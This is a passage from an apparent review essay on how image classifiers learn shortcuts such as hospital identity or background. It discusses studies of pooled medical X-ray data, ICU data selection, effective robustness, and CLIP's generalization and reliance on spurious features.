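When the two hospitals had equal disease rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the merged test set. When the rates were unequal, its AUC rose on the merged test set and fell in Indiana. Predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.71 at rates of 9% and 1%, and 0.76 at 9.9% and 0.1%, so the network could have made much of its improvement on the merged set by identifying the hospital rather than signs of disease in the lungs.

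This is the study's clearest evidence that pooling can create a harmful shortcut, because the number of patients and the choice of hospitals stayed the same. The Indiana figures are imprecise, with intervals extending about 0.09 on either side, so no single fall from 0.732 is convincing alone. But all four unequal sets did worse than the equal one.

The full pooled dataset also had very unequal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, yet the network trained on it reached 0.815 in Indiana, higher than any network in this experiment. It had about 16 times as many pneumonia X-rays, which may have taught it enough about the disease to outweigh the harm from the shortcut. A balanced dataset of the same size might have done better still, but building one from Mount Sinai and NIH data would have required discarding most of the Mount Sinai cases or finding thousands more at NIH.

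### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Because neither source supplied both, every systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this practice with two datasets.

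- One combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH.
- The other combined 1,596 X-rays from BIMCV-COVID-19+, a collection of COVID-19 patients from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative ones from PadChest, a collection from a single hospital in the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs above 0.99 when they tested each network on new X-rays from the dataset used to train it, but only 0.76 and 0.70 when they tested it on the other dataset. They had expected the Spanish data to be safer because both parts came from one region and had been published by one research team. The networks trained on these data failed in the same way, so choosing similar sources did not make up for the lack of overlap.

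The fall could have had other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler models had the same gap, so excess capacity did not explain it. The positive labels might also have meant different things, since images chosen for publication probably show clear signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

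They then looked for the shortcuts by editing images. In one example, they gave a negative X-ray the left–right marker from a positive one, and the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, also raised the odds.

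The networks did learn something about the disease. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, and a second kind of network, trained to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, made the lungs cloudier and also changed markers and borders. But even the AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate how much the classifiers learned about the disease. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut in both, and testing on a held-out source would not reveal this or any other shortcut that also works there.

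More X-rays from the same sources would not have helped, because NIH already supplied over 100,000, all negative for COVID-19. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating institution collect both positive and negative cases.

There is some evidence that careful curation matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative cases in four COVID-19 collections. Either was enough in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither was enough in the three collections that medical professionals curated, two of which came from several institutions. This rules out only two shortcuts, but it shows that a collection from several hospitals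 can be free of them.

### Adding a second hospital in 108 comparisons

Even when every hospital supplies both classes, their disease rates usually differ. Compton and colleagues measured how often this difference is enough to make pooling harmful, using four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), NIH (113,000) and PadChest (100,000). For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding", they trained DenseNet-121 on one hospital's data and then on that hospital's data plus another's. With four starting hospitals, three additions for each and nine labels, they made 108 comparisons, and they repeated each training run three times.

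The test used held-out X-rays from both the original hospital and the added one. This favoured pooling, because the extra training data came from the hospital where the first classifier was weakest. The test measured worst-group accuracy over four groups, the diseased and healthy patients at each hospital.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%) and raised it in the other 61. When the merged data were cut to the size of the original dataset, to separate the effect of variety from that of size, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons. Some of the benefit of pooling therefore came from having more images, but replacing part of one hospital's data with another's still helped in about half of the comparisons.

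#### The pattern of a hospital shortcut

Suppose a disease is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B. A rule that reports disease for every X-ray from A and none from B is right for diseased patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong for all others. If a network starts to use such a rule, its accuracy should rise for the patients the rule gets right and fall for the rest. If the network instead learns more about the disease, its accuracy should not fall for either group.

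Compton and colleagues found this combination of a rise and a fall in 37 of the 47 declines. They also found that a simple linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal values of every disease network, including networks trained at a single hospital, and even for hospitals that had contributed no training data. The same values gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. An 8-by-8-pixel square from the middle of the image was enough to identify the correct hospital out of four 73% of the time.

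Recognising the source gave the networks trained on a single hospital's data no advantage in training, yet it could still be identified from their internal values. This check therefore shows only that the cue is easy to use. The rise and fall in accuracy between groups is better evidence that the pooled networks did use it.

#### Pneumonia and an enlarged heart

Adding data nearly always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but for pneumonia it seldom improved that accuracy and often greatly reduced it. The rates of both conditions vary severalfold between the hospitals. Cardiomegaly, for example, appears in 17.05% of MIMIC images and 2.51% of NIH images.

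Compton and colleagues suggest that the difference arises from how visible the conditions are. An enlarged heart changes the outline of a large organ, so a network can predict the label well without knowing the hospital. Pneumonia is harder to see, so knowing the hospital improves the prediction more. This agrees with the two-cue example, where the classifier follows the background only if the background predicts the label better than the lesion does. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, which supports the claim that pneumonia is harder. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that visibility is not the only possible explanation, because the hospitals may also have labelled the conditions differently.

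### Whether the decision threshold explains the declines

Accuracies of 16% and 36% are well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, which suggests that the networks rarely predicted the rarer one. Each network had one output per class, and the higher output presumably decided the answer, so the network would predict disease whenever its estimated probability exceeded 50%. With this threshold fixed, worst-group accuracy can change merely because the disease becomes rarer in the training data.

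Suppose a network's predictions do not depend on which hospital a scan came from, and it classifies a patient as diseased when the probability of disease is above 50%. At hospital A, 20% of patients have the disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. A shadow that is six times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%, and a network trained on hospital A's scans classifies the patient as diseased. Adding an equal number of training scans from hospital B, where the rate is 2%, lowers the overall rate to 11%. The same shadow then gives a probability of 43%, and the network classifies the patient as healthy. It now misses more disease at both hospitals, although it ranks the patients in the same order as before. Lowering the threshold would correct this without changing the data.

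Some of Compton and colleagues' results fit a shifted threshold as well as they fit a shortcut. For most diseases, worst-group accuracy worsened as the disease became rarer in the added data relative to the original data. A regression on the ratio of the two disease rates and the type of disease gave predictions that correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes. Holding the dataset size constant by removing examples at random does not distinguish the two explanations, because it leaves the disease rate of the merged data unchanged.

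The pattern in 37 of the 47 declines is more informative, because average accuracy moved in opposite directions for the two groups favoured by the shortcut and the other two groups. When a network reports disease less often, accuracy falls for diseased patients and rises for healthy ones. If these changes were equally large at both hospitals, the two averages would move in the same direction.

But the changes need not be equal. Suppose the shift lowers results by 5 points among diseased patients at A and by 20 points at B, where the signs are fainter, and raises them by 10 points among healthy patients at both. The groups that a shortcut would favour then gain 2.5 points on average and the others lose 5, even though the network ignores the hospital. The pattern therefore makes a shortcut more likely but does not prove that there is one in any particular case.

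They also found that in 44 of the 47 declines, the worst-performing group was one that a classifier relying on the shortcut would misclassify. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 improvements, where pooling did no harm.

The AUC within each hospital would test more directly whether pooling made the network worse at detecting the disease, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Compton and colleagues plot AUCs in an appendix, but they count declines only by worst-group accuracy. They chose that measure because a classifier can have a high AUC and still miss most cases of the disease at one hospital.

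Zech and colleagues' experiment with equal and unequal disease rates fills part of this gap. It kept the overall disease rate at 5% and measured the AUC, so a shift in the threshold can't explain why networks trained on the unequal sets did worse in Indiana. Together, the two studies make it likely that hospital shortcuts cause some of the 47 declines. The 43% figure is better read as the share of cases in which pooling hurts developers who keep the usual threshold. Pooling probably damages what the network has learned about the disease in a smaller share of cases.

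### Why equal disease rates did not always help

Compton and colleagues also tried to remove the link between hospital and disease by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until its rate matched the other's. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm. The balanced pair of hospitals also beat the single hospital in 33 of the 47, but in the other 14 it would have been better not to add the second hospital.

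Balancing was less useful in the 61 comparisons where pooling had already helped, and it lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of them. The results also depended on which hospital was added.

| Hospital added | Share of comparisons with a decline, merged as is | Share with a decline, after balancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| NIH | 59% | 22% |

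Disease rates do not fully explain the harm, because seven of the nine labels are rarer in PadChest than in NIH, yet adding PadChest did harm less often.

One drawback of balancing disease rates between hospitals is that it discards data. If 20% of patients at one hospital and 2% at the other have the disease, matching the rates means discarding about 92% of the second hospital's healthy patients. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the dataset constant, a balanced pair of hospitals did worse than an unbalanced pair in 16% of comparisons, compared with about a quarter when size could vary. Weighting the examples would keep all the data, but they did not test it.

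Balancing also makes the disease more common in the merged data, which leads the network to report it more often. Some of the improvement in the 45 cases could come from this higher rate. The comparison with a single hospital avoids the problem when the original hospital has the higher rate, because balancing then leaves the overall rate unchanged.

Balancing can also fail because equal disease rates make the hospital uninformative on its own, but it may still help the network predict disease when combined with the image. Suppose 10% of patients at each hospital have the disease, which causes a haze on the image in 80% of them. Hospital A's scanner also produces a haze in 5% of healthy patients, and hospital B's older scanner does so in 30%.

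| Source of a hazy scan | Probability of disease |
| --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 64% |
| Hospital B | 23% |
| Unknown, equal numbers from each | 34% |

A network gives the right probability at each hospital if it can recognise the hospital. Otherwise it estimates 34% at both, and at a threshold of 50% it misses every diseased patient at hospital A. A network trained only at A would catch the diseased patients with a haze, so adding data from hospital B causes the network to miss them, even though disease rates are the same at both hospitals.

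In Compton and colleagues' networks, balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). This was also the condition for which the hospital was hardest to identify from the networks' internal values, with 93% accuracy against 99% for the others. Atelectasis is only one label out of nine, so the result suggests a link but does not confirm it. Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' disease rates were very different.

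### Choosing hospitals for intensive-care data

Before obtaining a hospital's data, developers would like to know whether adding it will help or hurt. Shen and colleagues tried to predict this for models that use intensive care records from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the patient will die. They took 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing from each of the 12 largest hospitals in eICU, a public collection of records from 208 American hospitals.

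Unlike Compton and colleagues, Shen and colleagues tested only at the original hospital. Adding data from one other hospital at a time gave 132 combinations, some of which improved performance and some of which worsened it. With logistic regression, a simple linear method, data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Shen and colleagues show all the combinations as a colour map but don't count the gains and losses, so they give no figure comparable to Compton and colleagues' 43%.

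They also trained a model only on one hospital's records and tested it at another. This usually worked worse than training on the test hospital's own records, but sometimes it worked better. At hospital 73, a model trained on data from hospital 199 had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own data. Only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, so 1,500 of its patients would include fewer than 30 deaths. How well a hospital's data worked alone correlated at 0.47 with how much they helped when added to other training data.

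Testing every candidate in this way requires its full data. Shen and colleagues wanted a guide that needed less data, so they trained a logistic classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart. They used its confidence in identifying the new hospital's patients as a score of how much the hospitals differ. This score correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model was moved from one hospital to the other. Differences in the patients' age, sex, race or death rates did not correlate significantly with the change. Scores computed from 100 patients agreed closely with those from 2,000, so the method needs few records.

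A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so the score predicts only weakly for any single hospital. Shen and colleagues tested the score on a coarser choice, between the three closest and the three most distant hospitals. For hospital 199, logistic regression gave these results.

| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
| --- | --- |
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| With the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
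| With a mixture from all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three most distant hospitals | 0.826 |

Training on four times as much data raised the AUC by 0.013 when the data came from similar hospitals and lowered it by 0.016 when the data came from dissimilar ones. These differences are small for a test of 400 patients, which would include only 20 to 40 deaths at the usual rates. Data from the closest hospitals also gave better results than data from the most distant ones at hospital 443, but Shen and colleagues report results of this strategy for only those two hospitals.

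Adding data from the three closest hospitals did not reliably improve accuracy for the worst-served racial group. It raised that group's accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute such swings to the small number of patients in some groups.

Choosing similar hospitals is also a poor way to correct a shortcut, because hospitals with the same practices provide few counterexamples. The score is more useful for improving a model at one hospital than for building a model that works anywhere.

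### Where pooling helped

Whether pooling improves a classifier depends on where the developer will use it. Shen and colleagues show this with models that predict income from census records, starting with data on 4,000 people from South Dakota. Adding 12,000 people from California lowered the accuracy of logistic regression in South Dakota by 2.5 percentage points, but raised it from 76.8% to 78.4% on a test set that mixed the sources.

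The hospital studies have similar results. In 61 of Compton and colleagues' comparisons, adding the second hospital's data improved performance on the worst of the four groups. Classifiers were most likely to benefit when the first hospital had few diseased patients, because they had too few examples of the disease to learn from. In these cases pooling can help even if the classifier also learns a hospital shortcut, because the improvement in recognising the disease outweighs the harm from the shortcut.

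Both hospitals in those comparisons had supplied training data, so the results do not show how pooling affects performance at a third hospital. Zech and colleagues tested this at Indiana, where the pooled network's AUC was 0.06 higher than that of the better single-hospital network, even though pneumonia rates at the training hospitals differed nearly thirtyfold. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test included only 39 cases.

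Training on data from many sites does not guarantee that a classifier's accuracy will remain similar across age groups in a new population. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a network to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two American states. On new cases from the same service, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

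Schrouff and colleagues traced the change to several shifts. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common than among American patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed. Among older women with one common type of growth, for instance, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. All 17 American sites used the same teledermatology service, so they may have varied little in the ways that mattered. The gap in Colombia might have been larger with fewer training sites, but the study did not train a network on a single site for comparison.

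## Comparisons of models trained on web-scale data

Web image collections are far more varied than the images from the 17 sites in Schrouff and colleagues' study. They contain hundreds of millions of pictures, taken or drawn by people with different equipment and purposes. If the rare-events argument of Halevy and colleagues holds for images, a classifier trained on such a collection should rely less on shortcuts. Tests of this idea provide the best evidence that scale and variety help. Most of these tests use ImageNet as the familiar setting and other collections of images from the same classes as the shifted setting.

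### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses a hypothetical example to show that accuracy after a shift reflects both how good a classifier is in general and how well it withstands the shift. One classifier scores 80% on familiar images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate after the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

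To separate them, they took 78 standard networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ImageNet's own test set. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that curve:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the familiar test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. A model with ρ = 0 does as well after the shift as its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect.

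Several shifted test sets recur in this research:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced ImageNet's test set, with small unintended differences.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, from unusual viewpoints and in unusual positions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

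Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models, including 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, for instance by training on distorted images. These techniques gave little or no effective robustness on test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and its benefits were small and uneven. One network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. Of two networks trained with JFT-300M, the Google collection that Sun and colleagues used, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, reaching 29 points for some models.

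They also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Reducing the number of classes did not change it either. Within this range, more images from the same source made a network more accurate, but no more robust than its accuracy predicted.

### The accuracy line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how widely this regularity holds. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. They plotted each accuracy p as Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the normal distribution function. On this scale the points often fell close to a straight line.

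| Familiar and shifted data | Models | R² of the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 and a new version of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, earlier and later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, familiar and new locations (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, familiar and new locations (no pretraining) | 63 | 0.536 |

Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and lies half a unit below the diagonal. A model with 80% accuracy on familiar data then scores 63% after the shift, and one with 95% scores 87%. Accuracy falls by 17 points for the first model and eight for the second, although both have an effective robustness of zero. A developer who looked only at these drops would wrongly conclude that the second model is more resistant to the shift.

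Varying the amount of training data from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, training for longer, or changing the size of the model moved models along the line but not off it. More data of the same kind therefore improved accuracy in both settings, whereas in the two-cue example more scans from the same hospital slightly lowered accuracy elsewhere. This is probably because the object is a better guide to the class than its surroundings in most of these photographs, so a network that gets better at recognising objects improves in both settings. The line stays below the diagonal, however, so a shortfall remains.

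The regularity can also fail completely. In Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images from several hospitals, the shift comes largely from differences in staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Strong data augmentation reduced this spread but did not eliminate it. Developers of medical classifiers therefore can't assume that better results at the training hospitals will carry over to new ones, though that assumption works well for ImageNet.

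### How CLIP rose above the line

CLIP, the model that Benabbas and colleagues later tested on potato leaves, produced a much larger gain. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network converts each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training makes the two lists more similar for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. To classify ImageNet photographs zero-shot, meaning without using ImageNet's labelled examples, CLIP compares each photograph with one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a banana".

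Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about six. A training set this large may already contain the test images, so Radford and colleagues searched it for duplicates of images from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 percentage points.

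Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image network, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. It fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. The model lost most of its effective robustness. This would be expected if the extra accuracy came from features that predict the class only in ImageNet, but they did not claim to know whether spurious correlations were the cause.

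Radford and colleagues also warned that a zero-shot model can still use spurious correlations shared by its training data and the test. CLIP's robustness also did not extend to every unfamiliar kind of image. It correctly classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits, fewer than a basic statistical model applied to the raw pixels, and a search of its training data found almost no images resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of generalizing to unfamiliar data and instead relies on a training set so varied that little falls outside it.

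*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) supports this narrower interpretation. CLIP did better than comparable standard models on natural shifts, but generally not on the benchmark's other kinds of test.

### Data, captions and training objective

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in at least five ways. It was trained on more images, on a different mix of images, and with captions instead of class labels. It also used a contrastive objective, which compares matching image-caption pairs with mismatched ones, and it classified images using phrases. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigated which of these differences affected robustness.

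To test the effect of the captions, they needed images with both class labels and original text. Many ImageNet images came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 images. They trained one set of models on the images with their captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line, well below the original CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

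In the reverse experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the web images and removed most of the language. They started from a network trained only on the images in YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. They then gave an image a class label if its caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, and trained the network further on the resulting 1.7 million labelled images.

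| Training on YFCC-15M | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels from matching words | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The network without a language model came close to CLIP on both measures and had similar effective robustness. In over a hundred further trials, the wording of the phrases did not account for CLIP's robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet images did not produce much of it either.

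Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly, by making it easy to assemble varied images without consistent labels. Their evidence against a direct effect of captions is strong because both kinds of model trained on the same images. Their evidence against an effect of dataset size is less direct. It relies on the earlier finding that training on random fractions of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged, and those experiments did not approach 400 million images. The YFCC models were also far less accurate than the original CLIP. The main limitation is that the study does not show which property of the distribution matters. A web collection might help because its photographs are more varied, or simply because it already contains sketches and paintings.

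### Mixing web sources

If variety is what helps, combining several web sources should help more. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources of 5 to 15 million image–text pairs each: Flickr (YFCC), web pages from the Common Crawl archive (LAION), other web pages (Conceptual Captions), Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models on each source and compared the models' effective robustness.

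No data source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. The carefully curated Wikipedia images did not necessarily outperform sources with little filtering.

Nguyen and colleagues then combined Flickr and LAION. When they trained models on 7.5 million pairs from each, the line lay between those for models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line, so the result did not depend on holding the total fixed. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, had the same effect as training one model on an equal mixture. Other combinations of sources also produced models that were less robust than those trained on the best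 source alone.

How much this counts against mixing depends on what the developer wants. Suppose one source gives an effective robustness of 12 points on sketches and 2 on ObjectNet, another gives 4 and 8, and an equal mixture gives 8 and 5. The mixture is worse than the best source on each test, but its lower score is 5, compared with 2 and 4 for the two sources. It may be the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which shift to expect. A larger mixture can also raise accuracy after a shift by moving models further along the line, a benefit that effective robustness is designed to exclude.

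The result is evidence against the idea that a model inherits the strengths of every source in its training data. When a developer knows where a model will be used, adding data from sources less suited to that setting can make the model perform worse there, as adding data from a distant hospital did in some of Shen and colleagues' trials.

### Removing sketches from the training data

The remaining question about CLIP is whether it learned something that transfers to new kinds of image or had already trained on those kinds. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined this with LAION-400M, an open web collection that other researchers had used to reproduce CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates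 of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but 35% of those with no close match.

They removed repeated images from the collection, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training images. Then, for each test sketch, they deleted every training image that was more similar to it than the most similar ImageNet image was, using another CLIP model to measure similarity. This removed 8.3 million images and left the web collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

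Deleting images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model would be expected to score only about 14%, based on its ImageNet accuracy, so the deleted images accounted for about five of the 36 points by which CLIP exceeded that score. On ImageNet-R, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. These results looked like good evidence that scale and variety had taught CLIP more general features.

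But the deletion removed only images that resembled test images, so many others in the same style remained. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, similar sketches of dogs were deleted, but sketches of many other things were not. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later estimated that at least 6.4% of the reduced collection, or more than ten million images, were still renditions (sketches, paintings and other graphics).

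In the later study, the researchers removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, depending on whether the images preserved fine textures. Classifiers trained on part of these labels sorted the rest of the collection, with a threshold strict enough that 98% of the images assigned to a class belonged there. This gave the researchers 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because many contained images of the wrong kind, and then trained CLIP on collections of equal size.

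| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. Adding back only clear renditions restored the accuracy (second row), which shows that their absence caused the drop. Comparing only the first and last rows would not establish this, because the photographs-only collection also lacks the many ambiguous images in LAION. The loss was similar at every size from 4 to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing style. The 17.8% figure may be slightly too high, because a 2% sorting error would leave the collection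 with about a million images that are not clean photographs.

Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On the shifted sets that contain photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), the photographs-only model had as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. A varied collection of photographs therefore helps with unfamiliar photographs, including objects against random backgrounds, but helps much less with a kind of image that the collection lacks.

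The two studies are consistent if CLIP can combine what it learns about dogs from photographs with what it learns about sketches from drawings of other things. In that case, a large collection may not need full overlap, with every class in every context. The earlier study raises this possibility but leaves it open, because its deletions did not remove every sketch of the tested classes.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

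Most of these tests measure how models handle images that look unfamiliar. A model that relies on shortcuts can also fail on an ordinary photograph if the background suggests the wrong animal. Existing test sets are poorly suited to finding CLIP's shortcuts because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces CounterAnimal, a test set designed around CLIP's own weaknesses.

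They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear or mislabelled pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand, using categories such as snow, grass, water and sky. Then they ran a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background where the model did best in an "easy" group and those with the background where it did worst in a "hard" group. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

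That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. Wang and colleagues say the easy backgrounds are the common ones, which is plausible for these animals. But they chose the backgrounds by the model's accuracy, not by counting how often each occurs in LAION.

Other models had smaller but still substantial drops. The table shows a selection, with the CLIP models in order of increasing size (B, L and bigG).

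| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp, filtered, 1 billion | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
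| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection, 400 million | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

#### Comparison with ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet models were more robust on this test than CLIP models, the opposite of the result on the older test sets. The size of the difference depends on the models compared. ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on two billion LAION images have almost the same accuracy on easy photographs, and their drops differ by less than a point. Among models with about 85% accuracy on easy photographs, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 loses 10.0 points and OpenAI's CLIP loses 15.1. Among those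 with about 89%, the difference is under two points.

The comparison also favours ImageNet models in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues chose photographs on which a CLIP model failed, so the photographs were bound to be hard for similar models. That model has the largest drop of all, 30.2 points, while a model of the same design trained on OpenAI's data loses 23.5. Second, the models had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the ImageNet models had been trained on with labelled examples. The reversal still shows that each kind of model can look robust on tests built around the other's weaknesses.

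#### What else differs between the groups

Differences other than the background also contribute to the drop in accuracy. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded and may be partly hidden by branches. An animal may also be smaller in the picture, or photographed from an angle at which it resembles a similar species. Any of these differences would lower accuracy on the hard group even if the model did not use the background as a shortcut.

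The ImageNet models give a rough idea of how much this matters, since they lost 8 to 20 points on the same photographs. Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider these backgrounds a weakness specific to CLIP. Either ImageNet models partly rely on the same shortcut, or some of the photographs are harder for all models. Cutting out each animal and placing it on both backgrounds, as Waterbirds does with birds, would separate these explanations, but the images would look less natural.

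Independent work supports the claim that CLIP can learn such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model with one core and one spurious feature, CLIP's objective leads to reliance on the background when the background is prominent and strongly correlated with the caption. They also trained existing CLIP models further on pictures of nine kinds of object, each paired with a particular background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, training with CLIP's objective gave no more robustness than training with class labels, and mentioning the colour in the caption did not help. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions by themselves add no robustness.

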